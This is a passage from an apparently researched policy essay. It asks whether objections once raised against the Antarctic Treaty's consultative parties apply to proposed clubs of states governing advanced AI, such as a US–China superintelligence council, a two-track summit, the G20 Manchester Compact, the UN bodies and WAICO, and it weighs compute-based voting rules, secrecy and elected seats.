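Ukraine's political objection is stronger morally than legally. Some European states have argued that helping to attack another country threatens the treaty's principle of peaceful use, even if the war is outside Antarctica. Shibata finds this reasoning extremely tenuous and fears that parties could use it against any applicant accused of violating the UN Charter. Applying it would also be unequal, because Russia, which launched the invasion, keeps its vote. Shibata would limit the precedent to cases in which an applicant is helping one consultative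 party to attack another.

In Hiroshima, Japan asked the parties to judge each application separately. India argued that the applicants were equally deserving, so the parties should admit all of them or none, The Odessa Journal reported. The head of Ukraine's Antarctic centre, Yevhen Dykyi, compared this to the tactics of terrorist regimes. Under the consensus rule, India's position meant that Ukraine's objection to Belarus would also keep out Canada and Türkiye, both of which Ukraine supported. Türkiye had apparently come close to success in private negotiations. The parties postponed Colombia's request for procedural reasons and expect to consider all four in Incheon, South Korea, in May 2027.

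Malaysia has not yet reached that stage. Two Malaysian Antarctic officials wrote in Malay Mail (May 2026) that the country has no voting rights but contributes through research and diplomacy. They presented Mahathir's campaign as the start of this engagement. The research is still small and depends on other countries. Ibrahim (2025), in *Malaysia's Scientific Antarctic Research Participation in the 2024/2025 Season*, reports that two Malaysian scientists did fieldwork that season, in collaboration with Türkiye and China. If Malaysia applied for a vote on that record, it would face the same doubts about infrastructure as Canada, and its programme is much smaller.

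## Small groups of states proposed to govern advanced AI

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, so no group of states has the kind of authority over advanced AI that the consultative parties have over Antarctica. Researchers have proposed two arrangements that would put a small group in charge, and Britain wants to reach an agreement through an existing group, the G20. The UN and China have set up bodies open to every state, but did not design them to restrict what members build.

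| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence agreement | Proposal | As many states as possible, under a council of the United States and China |
| Two-track AI summit | Proposal | An inner track of 15 states and the European Union, and a wider outer track |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Exists | Institutes from nine countries and the European Union, as of early 2025 |
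| Manchester Compact | British plan for 2027 | To be agreed in the G20, which has 19 states, the European Union and the African Union |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Exists | 40 experts |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Exists | Open to all 193 UN members |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding agreement signed, not yet fully operating | 38 founding states |

Natorski (2025) writes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant international work on governing AI, although hundreds of guides and frameworks exist.

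### Proposals for an inner group

The stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their draft treaty would restrict AI training according to how much computation it uses:

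- Above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, members would ban training altogether. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that amount.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would need permission.
- Below 10²² operations, nobody would have to ask.

Members would also have to keep any large group of AI chips in a declared facility that is open to inspection. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

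Many states could join this agreement, but at first only the United States and China would sit on its Executive Council. The council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of a technical body that would run the system day to day. The council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

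Suppose that Norland, the imaginary UN member that joined the Antarctic Treaty, also joined this agreement and wanted to train a model in its own language with 10²³ operations, which would take about ten weeks on 16 H100s. Norland would have to report the project in advance and give the technical body supervised access to its code and data. It could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved in writing. Norland's own officials would have no such power over an American or Chinese project, and Norland would have no vote on the limits. The council's members would pay the regular budget, so Norland would not have to contribute to it.

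Norland also could not earn a council seat by meeting a fixed test, whereas in Antarctica it could try to qualify through research. Scher and colleagues expect that the council might add states with great power or particular leverage over AI development, and they leave the choice to negotiation. The council could invite members without a seat to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but this would not give them a vote.

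Scher and colleagues argue that a small council would let an agreement respond faster and more flexibly, because fewer parties would have to approve a change. They want speed because AI methods improve quickly. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year, so a limit that is safe now might soon be too high. They also argue that no agreement would work without the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. But they want to limit only the number of states that decide, and hope nearly all states will join. Even a council of two might be slow, since either rival could block any change.

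They compare the council to the board of governors in the nuclear non-proliferation system. That board belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency and has 35 members, 22 of which the agency's member states elect. The board is a good precedent for letting a smaller body decide, but a poor one for a council of two.

States that stayed out of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would fare much worse than states outside the Antarctic Treaty. Members would deny them AI chips and the equipment to make them, and could impose sanctions on a state that tried to build superintelligence. If that failed, members could take further steps to disrupt the project. Members of the Antarctic Treaty commit only to "appropriate efforts" consistent with the UN Charter. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement, and they suggest reaching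 it in stages.

The other proposal concerns the AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) suggests dividing them into two tracks. Track 1 would cover governing the most capable AI systems, and Track 2 would cover using AI in the public interest.

The proposed members of Track 1 are Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list includes India but not Malaysia. All sixteen attended the Bletchley Park summit. Thirteen other participants would move to the outer track, including all five from Africa and Latin America: Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

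Track 1 members would set their own agenda, choose each summit's host from among themselves and form the committee that runs the series. To qualify, a country might need strong AI capabilities, authority over leading developers, a concentration of experts or a developed system of regulation. Velasco and colleagues want the members to review these criteria periodically, but do not set a level a country must reach. They admit it is hard to determine which countries count as leaders in AI.

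Countries outside Track 1 could be invited to Track 2, where the host would set the agenda. The organisers would also keep in regular contact with the UN. But governments would concentrate on Track 1 when they negotiated political declarations. Leading AI companies would also join Track 1, possibly as observers, so OpenAI might attend meetings on advanced AI that were closed to Malaysia.

Velasco and colleagues wrote before the Paris summit of February 2025, where the French government expected more than 90 countries. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi a year later. The summits have therefore become broader, but they still lack the formal inner group that the proposal recommends.

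### Groups that already meet

National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced AI systems, already have a small group of their own. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

According to Velasco and colleagues, the network's members in early 2025 were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union's AI Office. The institutes work together on research and testing, and the network cannot make law for its members or anyone else. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, class the network as a body that selects members by shared values.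 China was not a member in early 2025, and Velasco and colleagues warn that it might feel excluded if the summits relied heavily on the network. They suggest that the network find ways to work with non-member countries.

The network's influence depends on whether governments adopt its methods, and Britain is now trying to bring its own institute's work to a larger group. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

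1. AI does what people want, and they can detect problems and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves the public, and malicious users cannot get hold of it.

Burnham first presented the plan in September. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he offered Britain as an honest broker. By November he had a stronger technical case, because Britain's AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in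 Miami. The talks also matter for Britain's domestic regulation, because its government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports.

The G20 is broader than the proposed inner track. It includes Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Türkiye, and the African Union has represented the rest of Africa since 2023. Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda are not members. The group has no founding treaty, it decides by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Both are G20 members, so either could also stop the compact from becoming a G20 agreement.

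The G20 has no fixed test for membership. Existing members decide whether to add a country, and the host can invite guests or keep a member away. The United States, which holds the presidency in 2026, announced in late 2025 that it would not invite South Africa to the Miami summit. The Antarctic Treaty's consultative parties, by contrast, never excluded South Africa during apartheid.

Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute. This could help governments that cannot test advanced models themselves, but it would not give them a say in the compact. Burnham's announcement leaves open whether states outside the G20 could help write the text or sign it later.

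### Bodies open to every state

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 members and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individual experts, and no more than two may come from the same country. The Assembly asked them to summarise the evidence, without prescribing policy, in an annual report presented at the Dialogue.

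The Assembly appointed the first panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States voted this time, although it had not participated in the Assembly's votes on Antarctica.

Every UN member can attend the Dialogue without passing a test of capability or values, and companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part too. The Assembly scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. It restricted both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI. Governments can use the Dialogue to look for common ground but not to impose rules on a country or company, so it gives a small country no power over the systems that American and Chinese companies build.

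China has promoted a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later.

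By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify its founding agreement. China's foreign ministry said it welcomed more members and was still working to get the organisation fully running, according to *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), a report by the Shanghai business news service 第一财经.

WAICO's purpose is very different from that of the proposed superintelligence agreement. According to a Chinese state television report, republished by the Haikou news site 海口网 as *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), WAICO will give priority to training, joint research and wider access to AI for developing countries. The report adds that membership will not unnecessarily limit a country's AI development or stop it from working with others. WAICO's rules therefore pose little risk to outsiders, but outsiders may miss out on its training and technology.

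The founding agreement covers decision-making and membership. According to the Chinese report, members will follow the principles of sovereign equality, mutual respect and joint consultation. Sovereign equality suggests one vote for each state, but it does not settle whether a majority can decide or each member has a veto. Formal equality also does not remove the influence of the host country, which is both the host and by far the strongest AI power named among the founders.

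UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's launch. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Lloydstone Jacobs had used the phrase "a handful of countries" against the Antarctic Treaty's consultative parties in 1983. Guterres also said that every nation needs a seat at the table. The UN Dialogue meets that standard, but WAICO, with 38 founders, does not yet.

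### How the 2026 study measures openness

Guey and colleagues compared fifteen AI bodies, agreements and policy documents in June 2026, a month before states signed the WAICO agreement. They scored each on breadth of membership, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body.

| Breadth | Body or document | Basis for entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values |
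| 0.30 | G7 code of conduct for AI developers | Shared values |
| 0.33 | EU AI Act, African Union strategy, Southeast Asian guide | Region |
| 0.40 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Shared values |
| 0.40 | Statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies | Club |
| 0.50 | Global Partnership on AI | Shared values |
| 0.50 | AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | Capability |
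| 0.55 | Seoul summit | Club |
| 0.60 | Bletchley Park summit | Club |
| 1.00 | UN panel and Dialogue, UNESCO recommendation, WAICO, China's 2023 AI initiative | Open to all |

They also scored what each one emphasises, adding points for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting points for rights and safety. The Western-led bodies mostly had narrow membership and stressed rights and safety. The UN panel and Dialogue, which share one entry, scored zero. WAICO scored +2. Only China's earlier initiative also combined open membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development.

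Some of this pattern may come from the scoring. Openness counts towards the second score, so a body that advertises open cooperation could do well on both scores. The study also uses its categories inconsistently. It defines four types of entry but labels three cases "club", a fifth type it doesn't define. It lists the OECD principles under capability in the table but discusses them alongside the bodies that select members by values.

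Guey and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on judgement and that they did not test whether independent researchers would reach the same ones. They also acknowledge that they had to assess WAICO by its stated plans, while they could assess several of the others by negotiated legal texts. Their score for WAICO's formal structure, one out of five, is now out of date because its founders have since agreed on decision procedures and membership rules. The first signatories named in the Chinese reports fit one of the study's predictions, that members would mostly be developing countries outside the Western-led bodies.

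The breadth score's greatest weakness for comparing AI bodies with the Antarctic Treaty is that it measures who can join, not who can decide. Any UN member can join the Antarctic Treaty, so the treaty would probably score 1.00, even though half of its members have no vote. The draft superintelligence agreement would also score highly if it admitted every willing state, even with Washington and Beijing making all its decisions.

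## Whether the Antarctic objections apply to an AI club

An AI club that admitted every state but let only two make decisions would be open to the complaint Malaysia made in 1983. How strong that complaint would be depends on what gives any international body the right to make rules, and on how closely AI resembles Antarctica.

### Fair participation and good results

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) define legitimacy as the right to rule, which includes the right to make rules and penalize violations. They distinguish this from the belief that an institution has the right to rule, since people can be wrong about that.

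A body can claim the right on two common grounds. One is fair participation, meaning the people it affects have had a say in its decisions. The other is good results, meaning it provides something valuable that nobody could get without it. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes a similar division and argues that a democratic theory of AI governance has to cover both. In the Antarctic debates, the consultative parties mostly appealed to results and Malaysia mostly appealed to participation. Each had a good case on its own ground, which may be one reason neither persuaded the other.

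Buchanan and Keohane think that neither the consent of states nor worldwide democracy is a good test. Many governments do not represent their people, and a weak state often cannot afford to refuse. Worldwide democracy would need a global public and global political institutions, which do not exist. They propose a standard with several parts instead:

- Democratic states continue to consent to the body.
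- The body does not persist in serious injustice, does more good than any feasible alternative, and keeps to its own procedures and goals.
- It gives outsiders the information they need to judge it, and lets them challenge its aims and the question of whom it answers to.

These are matters of degree. A body that does badly on one of them may still be legitimate if the alternatives are grim enough.

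The treaty system of 1983 did well on benefits and badly on information by Buchanan and Keohane's standard, though they do not discuss Antarctica. An AI club's benefits would be harder to prove. Inspectors could visit an Antarctic station and see that it had no missiles. If an AI club succeeded, the evidence would be the absence of a disaster, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the club had prevented one. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. An AI club that justified itself by results would therefore need to be more open than the consultative parties were.

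### The case for letting a few states decide

Few states could build the most dangerous systems. Poleg reports in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation behind notable frontier models. Hardware is almost as concentrated. *Geopolitics of AI*, a research collection from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the industry, estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If those two governments agreed on a limit, they would cover most of the training runs that could break it, and adding Antigua and Barbuda to the talks would not prevent any such runs.

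A small group could also finish negotiating rules in time for them to be useful. The conference that wrote the Law of the Sea Convention took nine years. Epoch AI found that, from 2023, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months. AI rules that took nine years to negotiate would be out of date by the time they were agreed.

Restraint by a few states may also protect everyone. The 1959 ban on nuclear explosions in Antarctica benefited Malaya as much as the twelve signatories, although Malaya had no part in writing it. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and did not result from a free and fair agreement.

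Buchanan and Keohane argue that requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. They also think that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states that dominate an institution than from powerful states acting outside one. Norland, the imaginary UN member, might resent a council of the United States and China but could be much worse off if the two raced each other without one.

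All this supports a club that restrains its own members, but gives much less support to one that decides how much risk the rest of the world should accept or who else may train a model.

### The case against

Countries outside the club share the risks of AI. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that people can use AI products across borders, so a country's own rules may not protect it from accidents and misuse elsewhere. The leading states would also get most of the profit and military advantage from more capable systems. They might therefore accept risks that Norland would refuse, since it would be equally exposed but gain little. This is an inference from their incentives and doesn't assume bad faith.

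A club would also need help from states outside it. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total AI computing power by the end of 2025. Any agreement that relied on tracking chips would depend partly on Malaysian customs officers.

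Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that researchers have underrated developing countries. These countries may host the supercomputers or cloud data centres that train advanced models. Their developers can modify models that others publish, and their workers supply much of the human feedback that companies use in training. They have also influenced earlier international rules on climate change and drug patents. Yet most have no part in the existing AI agreements. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that a hundred states were party to none of the seven most important AI initiatives.

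States that join late may not accept rules they did not write. Ho and colleagues expect that a governance club would make decisions easier but might make later members harder to recruit. Malaysia stayed out of the Antarctic Treaty for 28 years after it first put the subject on the UN's agenda. Its absence did little harm to the consultative parties, because it had no ships or stations there. A country with many data centres could do more harm by staying out of an AI club.

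The two cases are partly about different stages of an agreement. Two governments could probably start an agreement on the most capable AI systems, but they would need many others to keep it working once chips and knowledge spread. How they had treated those other governments at the start would then matter.

### Obligations without a vote

Malaysia called the Antarctic system "accession without representation", but a country with no expeditions took on very few obligations by acceding. The objection is much stronger against the draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues, under which Norland would need foreign approval for an ordinary national project. Norland also could not easily stay out, because members would deny it chips.

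Buchanan and Keohane argue that a weak country suffers so much by staying out of the World Trade Organization that its membership is hardly voluntary, so its consent does less to justify the rules. The same would be true of a state that joined an AI agreement to keep its supply of chips. The objection is weak against groups that only exchange research or issue declarations, since such groups impose nothing on outsiders.

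A country can also face obligations without any treaty. Fortune (2025) reported in March that the United States was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and that Malaysia planned to tighten its regulations under this pressure. Malaysia had no vote on the American export controls it was preparing to help enforce.

### A vote for training large models

In Antarctica, a state earned its vote by doing research. An AI club could copy this activity requirement by giving a vote to any state whose developers had trained a model with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Union already uses this figure to identify models that may pose "systemic" risks. Public data make it possible to estimate which states would qualify.

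Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted 33 such models as of June 2025. Eight of them, all American, have no numerical estimate. The table assigns the other 25 to their developers' home countries and shows what would happen if the club chose a higher threshold. The last column gives the 2025 price of enough Nvidia H100 chips to finish training in about six months, excluding buildings, power and staff. The six-month figure is based on chips averaging 40 per cent of their maximum speed, which is typical in training. At maximum speed they would need ten weeks.

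| Operations needed for a vote | American models | Chinese | French | Saudi | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁵ | 18 | 4 | 2 | 1 | $50 million |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | $100 million |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $150 million |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $200 million |
| 1 × 10²⁶ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $500 million |

On these figures, only the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia would have had a vote in mid-2025, excluding Britain, India and Japan. Saudi Arabia would have qualified through a single model from its state oil company, Aramco, and the estimate of that model's computation is only a tenth above the threshold. Quadrupling the threshold would have left only the United States with a vote. Many of the estimates are also rough. Where Epoch AI inferred a model's computation from its test scores, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough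 to add or remove a country.

The list of voters is probably longer now. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months. South Korea is the most likely newcomer. It produced five notable models in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States and 30 from China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The index selects models for their importance, not their size, so these counts do not prove that South Korea would qualify.

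Deciding which state had trained a model would cause disputes too. Google's AI laboratory has its headquarters in London, so Britain could claim a share of Google's models. A harder case came up in 2025, when Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models there on Nvidia chips and take them home. Under a loosely worded rule, China could claim the vote because it supplied the developers, Malaysia because it hosted the work, and the United States because an American company supplied the chips.

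The rule's main fault is that it would reward the activity the club exists to restrain. Norland could buy a vote for about $50 million in chips, or less if it rented them, and the model would not have to be useful, because the rule counts operations. Norland would also then have a laboratory whose staff wanted to continue the work. Some countries probably built Antarctic stations to get a vote, but the treaty was meant to encourage research, and the worst result was a crowded island and some unnecessary buildings.

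Adjusting the threshold would not fix this. Epoch AI points out that any rule based on training computation will cover a growing number of models unless its threshold rises over time. If the threshold stayed fixed, votes would become easy to obtain. If it rose, and a state kept its vote only while it met the current test, as Article IX(2) requires of later members in Antarctica, every voting state would have to train ever larger models to keep its vote.

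Giving votes only to states that have trained a model at 10²⁵ operations would make no sense alongside a strict limit on training. Scher and colleagues want to ban training above 10²⁴ operations. Under that ban, a state could qualify for a vote only if it had trained its model earlier or broke the law. The rule would permanently exclude states that had always shown restraint, while the early leaders kept their votes.

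The objection to making votes depend on capability is therefore stronger for AI than for Antarctica. A better activity requirement would count work that makes AI safer, such as testing models, inspecting data centres or publishing safety research. Poor countries would still struggle to pay for this work, but several could run an institute together and share a vote, much as Bangladesh proposed for Antarctica.

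### Secrecy

An AI club would have better reasons for secrecy than the consultative parties had, because few Antarctic papers could have helped anyone cause harm. The club would handle unpatched software flaws, test results on weapons, and perhaps the weights of advanced models (the numbers that store what a model has learned). It could reasonably withhold all of this from outsiders and even from most of its members' officials.

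The objection about decisions is stronger for an AI club than it was for the Antarctic Treaty group in 1983. Independent scientists could describe conditions in Antarctica, but much of the information about advanced AI is inside companies, so outsiders would depend heavily on what the club chose to publish. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that the most capable models were the least transparent.

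Buchanan and Keohane recommend a very strong presumption of openness that good reasons can overcome. They accept that negotiators who bargain in public may take extreme positions to impress people at home. An AI club could follow this advice by negotiating in private and withholding dangerous details, while publishing each decision, the reasons for it and the names of the members that objected, since none of that would help anyone build a weapon.

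### Risks and benefits for outsiders

The objection that distant events could harm a country gains more strength than any other Antarctic objection when applied to AI. India worried in 1956 that events in Antarctica might disturb the monsoon, but its evidence was weak. AI plainly affects people far from where companies build it, as Ho and colleagues' examples of cyberattacks and dangerous chemicals illustrate.

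This does not always support giving more states a vote, however. A Malaysian government that feared an AI-designed weapon might prefer a ban that two states agreed in a month to one that 193 states agreed in ten years. Malaysia's claim to a vote would be strongest when the club was about to permit something, such as a higher limit or a powerful new system, because the club would then be accepting a risk on Malaysia's behalf.

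The practical objection, over who benefits, is stronger for AI than it was for Antarctica. Antarctica produced no minerals, and the mining ban ended the quarrel over how to divide the proceeds. AI already makes money, so a club could end the same quarrel with a ban only by banning a large industry. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe a cycle in which the countries that attract the most AI investment also gain the most influence over its rules, which then helps them stay ahead.

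The claim to ownership is weaker, because the principle of common heritage does not transfer easily from Antarctica, which nobody made, to AI models, which companies paid to build. Outsiders still have some claim, because the models learned from text and images that people all over the world produced. A fairer argument for sharing is that a club which restricts what Norland may build owes Norland something in return.

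### A discredited member

African states wanted the consultative parties to exclude South Africa because of apartheid. A similar demand to exclude the United States or China would be harder for an AI club to meet, because losing one of the two leading developers would do far more harm to an AI agreement than losing South Africa would have done in Antarctica.

But in an AI club, a member's misconduct might concern AI itself. Buchanan and Keohane describe how the UN Commission on Human Rights lost credibility because its members included notorious human rights abusers, among them Libya, which chaired it in 2003. South Africa's apartheid did not contradict the Antarctic Treaty's rules, but a state that used AI to persecute its citizens, or secretly trained a model above the agreed limit, would contradict the purpose of an AI club. The objection is a stronger reason to exclude a state that has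 broken the club's own rules than to exclude an essential state for unrelated conduct. The club could suspend a smaller member's vote and keep inspecting its data centres, but if the United States or China were the offender, the agreement would probably collapse.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Governments ran most of the activity in Antarctica, but companies produced over 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year. Chesterman observes that private firms make many of the most important decisions, including what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. A government with a vote in an AI club might therefore promise restraint that its laws do not let it impose on companies.

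Chesterman also argues that states still have formidable powers, and cites American export controls on chips. But such controls can change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed controls on the weights of certain advanced models, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Antarctic measures were harder to abandon because each one needed the agreement of every consultative party.

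Unlike Antarctica, AI can be copied. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* records that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was only six or seven months behind the closed models in cyber skills. Ho and colleagues also cite estimates that the cost of the training computation needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A small club might therefore control a particular capability for a few years at most, unless it also controlled publication and chips. This weakens the complaint about unshared benefits, because outsiders can use published models, but it makes outsiders' cooperation on safety more necessary.

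AI also changes faster than treaties do. The EU's threshold dates from 2023 but became enforceable only in August 2026, by which time, according to Bertuzzi, it was out of date. The Madrid Protocol took more than six years to come into force. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a rate that would multiply it more than a thousandfold in six years. An AI agreement could not wait for every member to ratify each change, so a smaller body would have to act between conferences. The speed of change is also a reason to check often whether that body still deserves its powers.

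Finally, some outsiders have something to bargain with. In 1983, Malaysia could offer the consultative parties little except an end to its complaints. Lee (2026) reports in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* that Microsoft and Google are now leading the next expansion of AI computing capacity there. The Business Times' *AI and chips are turning Malaysia into Asia’s growth standout* (2026) calls the country an unlikely winner in the race to build AI infrastructure. Malaysia also hopes to move its chip-assembly industry into more advanced work, as Chan (2026) discusses in *Beyond the assembly line*.

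This leverage is limited, because the American companies could build their next data centres elsewhere and Washington could restrict the supply of chips. Malaysia's cooperation on customs and inspections is probably harder to replace than its land and electricity, so Malaysia would do best to bargain over enforcement. Taiwan has much more leverage, because one company there, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. But Taiwan is not a UN member, so a club open only to UN members would exclude it.

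### What a club could offer outsiders

Observer seats are the easiest concession for an AI club to make. Natorski found that the main AI initiatives developed within restricted groups but stayed open to interested non-members, so many governments would accept the idea. Observers can learn what the club is planning and argue against it. Antarctic experience suggests that this is not enough to keep them interested, since about half of the non-consultative parties did not attend the 2026 meeting. Observers at an AI club would also need staff who understood the technical papers, and members could help train those staff.

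Elected seats would give outsiders some power. The International Atomic Energy Agency already fills most of its board this way. For example, an AI council could have the United States and China as permanent members and five other members, one elected by each UN region. Raising a limit would require the votes of both permanent members and three of the five elected members. The permanent members could lower a limit on their own in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless three elected members agreed. Outsiders could then block a higher limit without being able to stop a quick response to danger. Both powers would keep their vetoes, so they would find this easier to accept than Antigua and Barbuda's plan for Antarctica. Elected members would still be open to pressure from whoever sold them chips.

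Members would give up the least by publishing the reasons for their decisions. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to justify their more controversial policies in public and give critics time to respond, as many national regulators do when they propose a rule. They stress that publication works only if independent groups can interpret and use the information. Environmental groups did this for Antarctica in the 1980s. An AI club could fund researchers in countries without a vote to do the same, provided it did not choose their conclusions.

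Shared access would answer the complaint about benefits. Ho and colleagues describe a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or buy advanced systems and make them available to countries that lack them. They compare it to Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries. They also warn that a system useful for medicine may be useful for weapons, and that many countries lack the infrastructure and training to benefit. Access might still persuade states to join an agreement and obey it, but it would not give them a say in the club's decisions, and a club that could withdraw access at will would have more power over them.

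A review on a fixed date would guard against the club's first members keeping control by default. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might have to reaffirm a treaty periodically to show that they still consent to it. The Antarctic Treaty allowed a review after thirty years but did not require one, and no consultative party has ever called one. For AI, an automatic review every two or three years would be more sensible. A failed review could end the safety limits along with the club's authority. To avoid this, the founders could write the agreement so that the voting arrangements expire but the limits stay in force. The United States and China would then have to renegotiate who decides, but neither could use the deadline to escape the limits.
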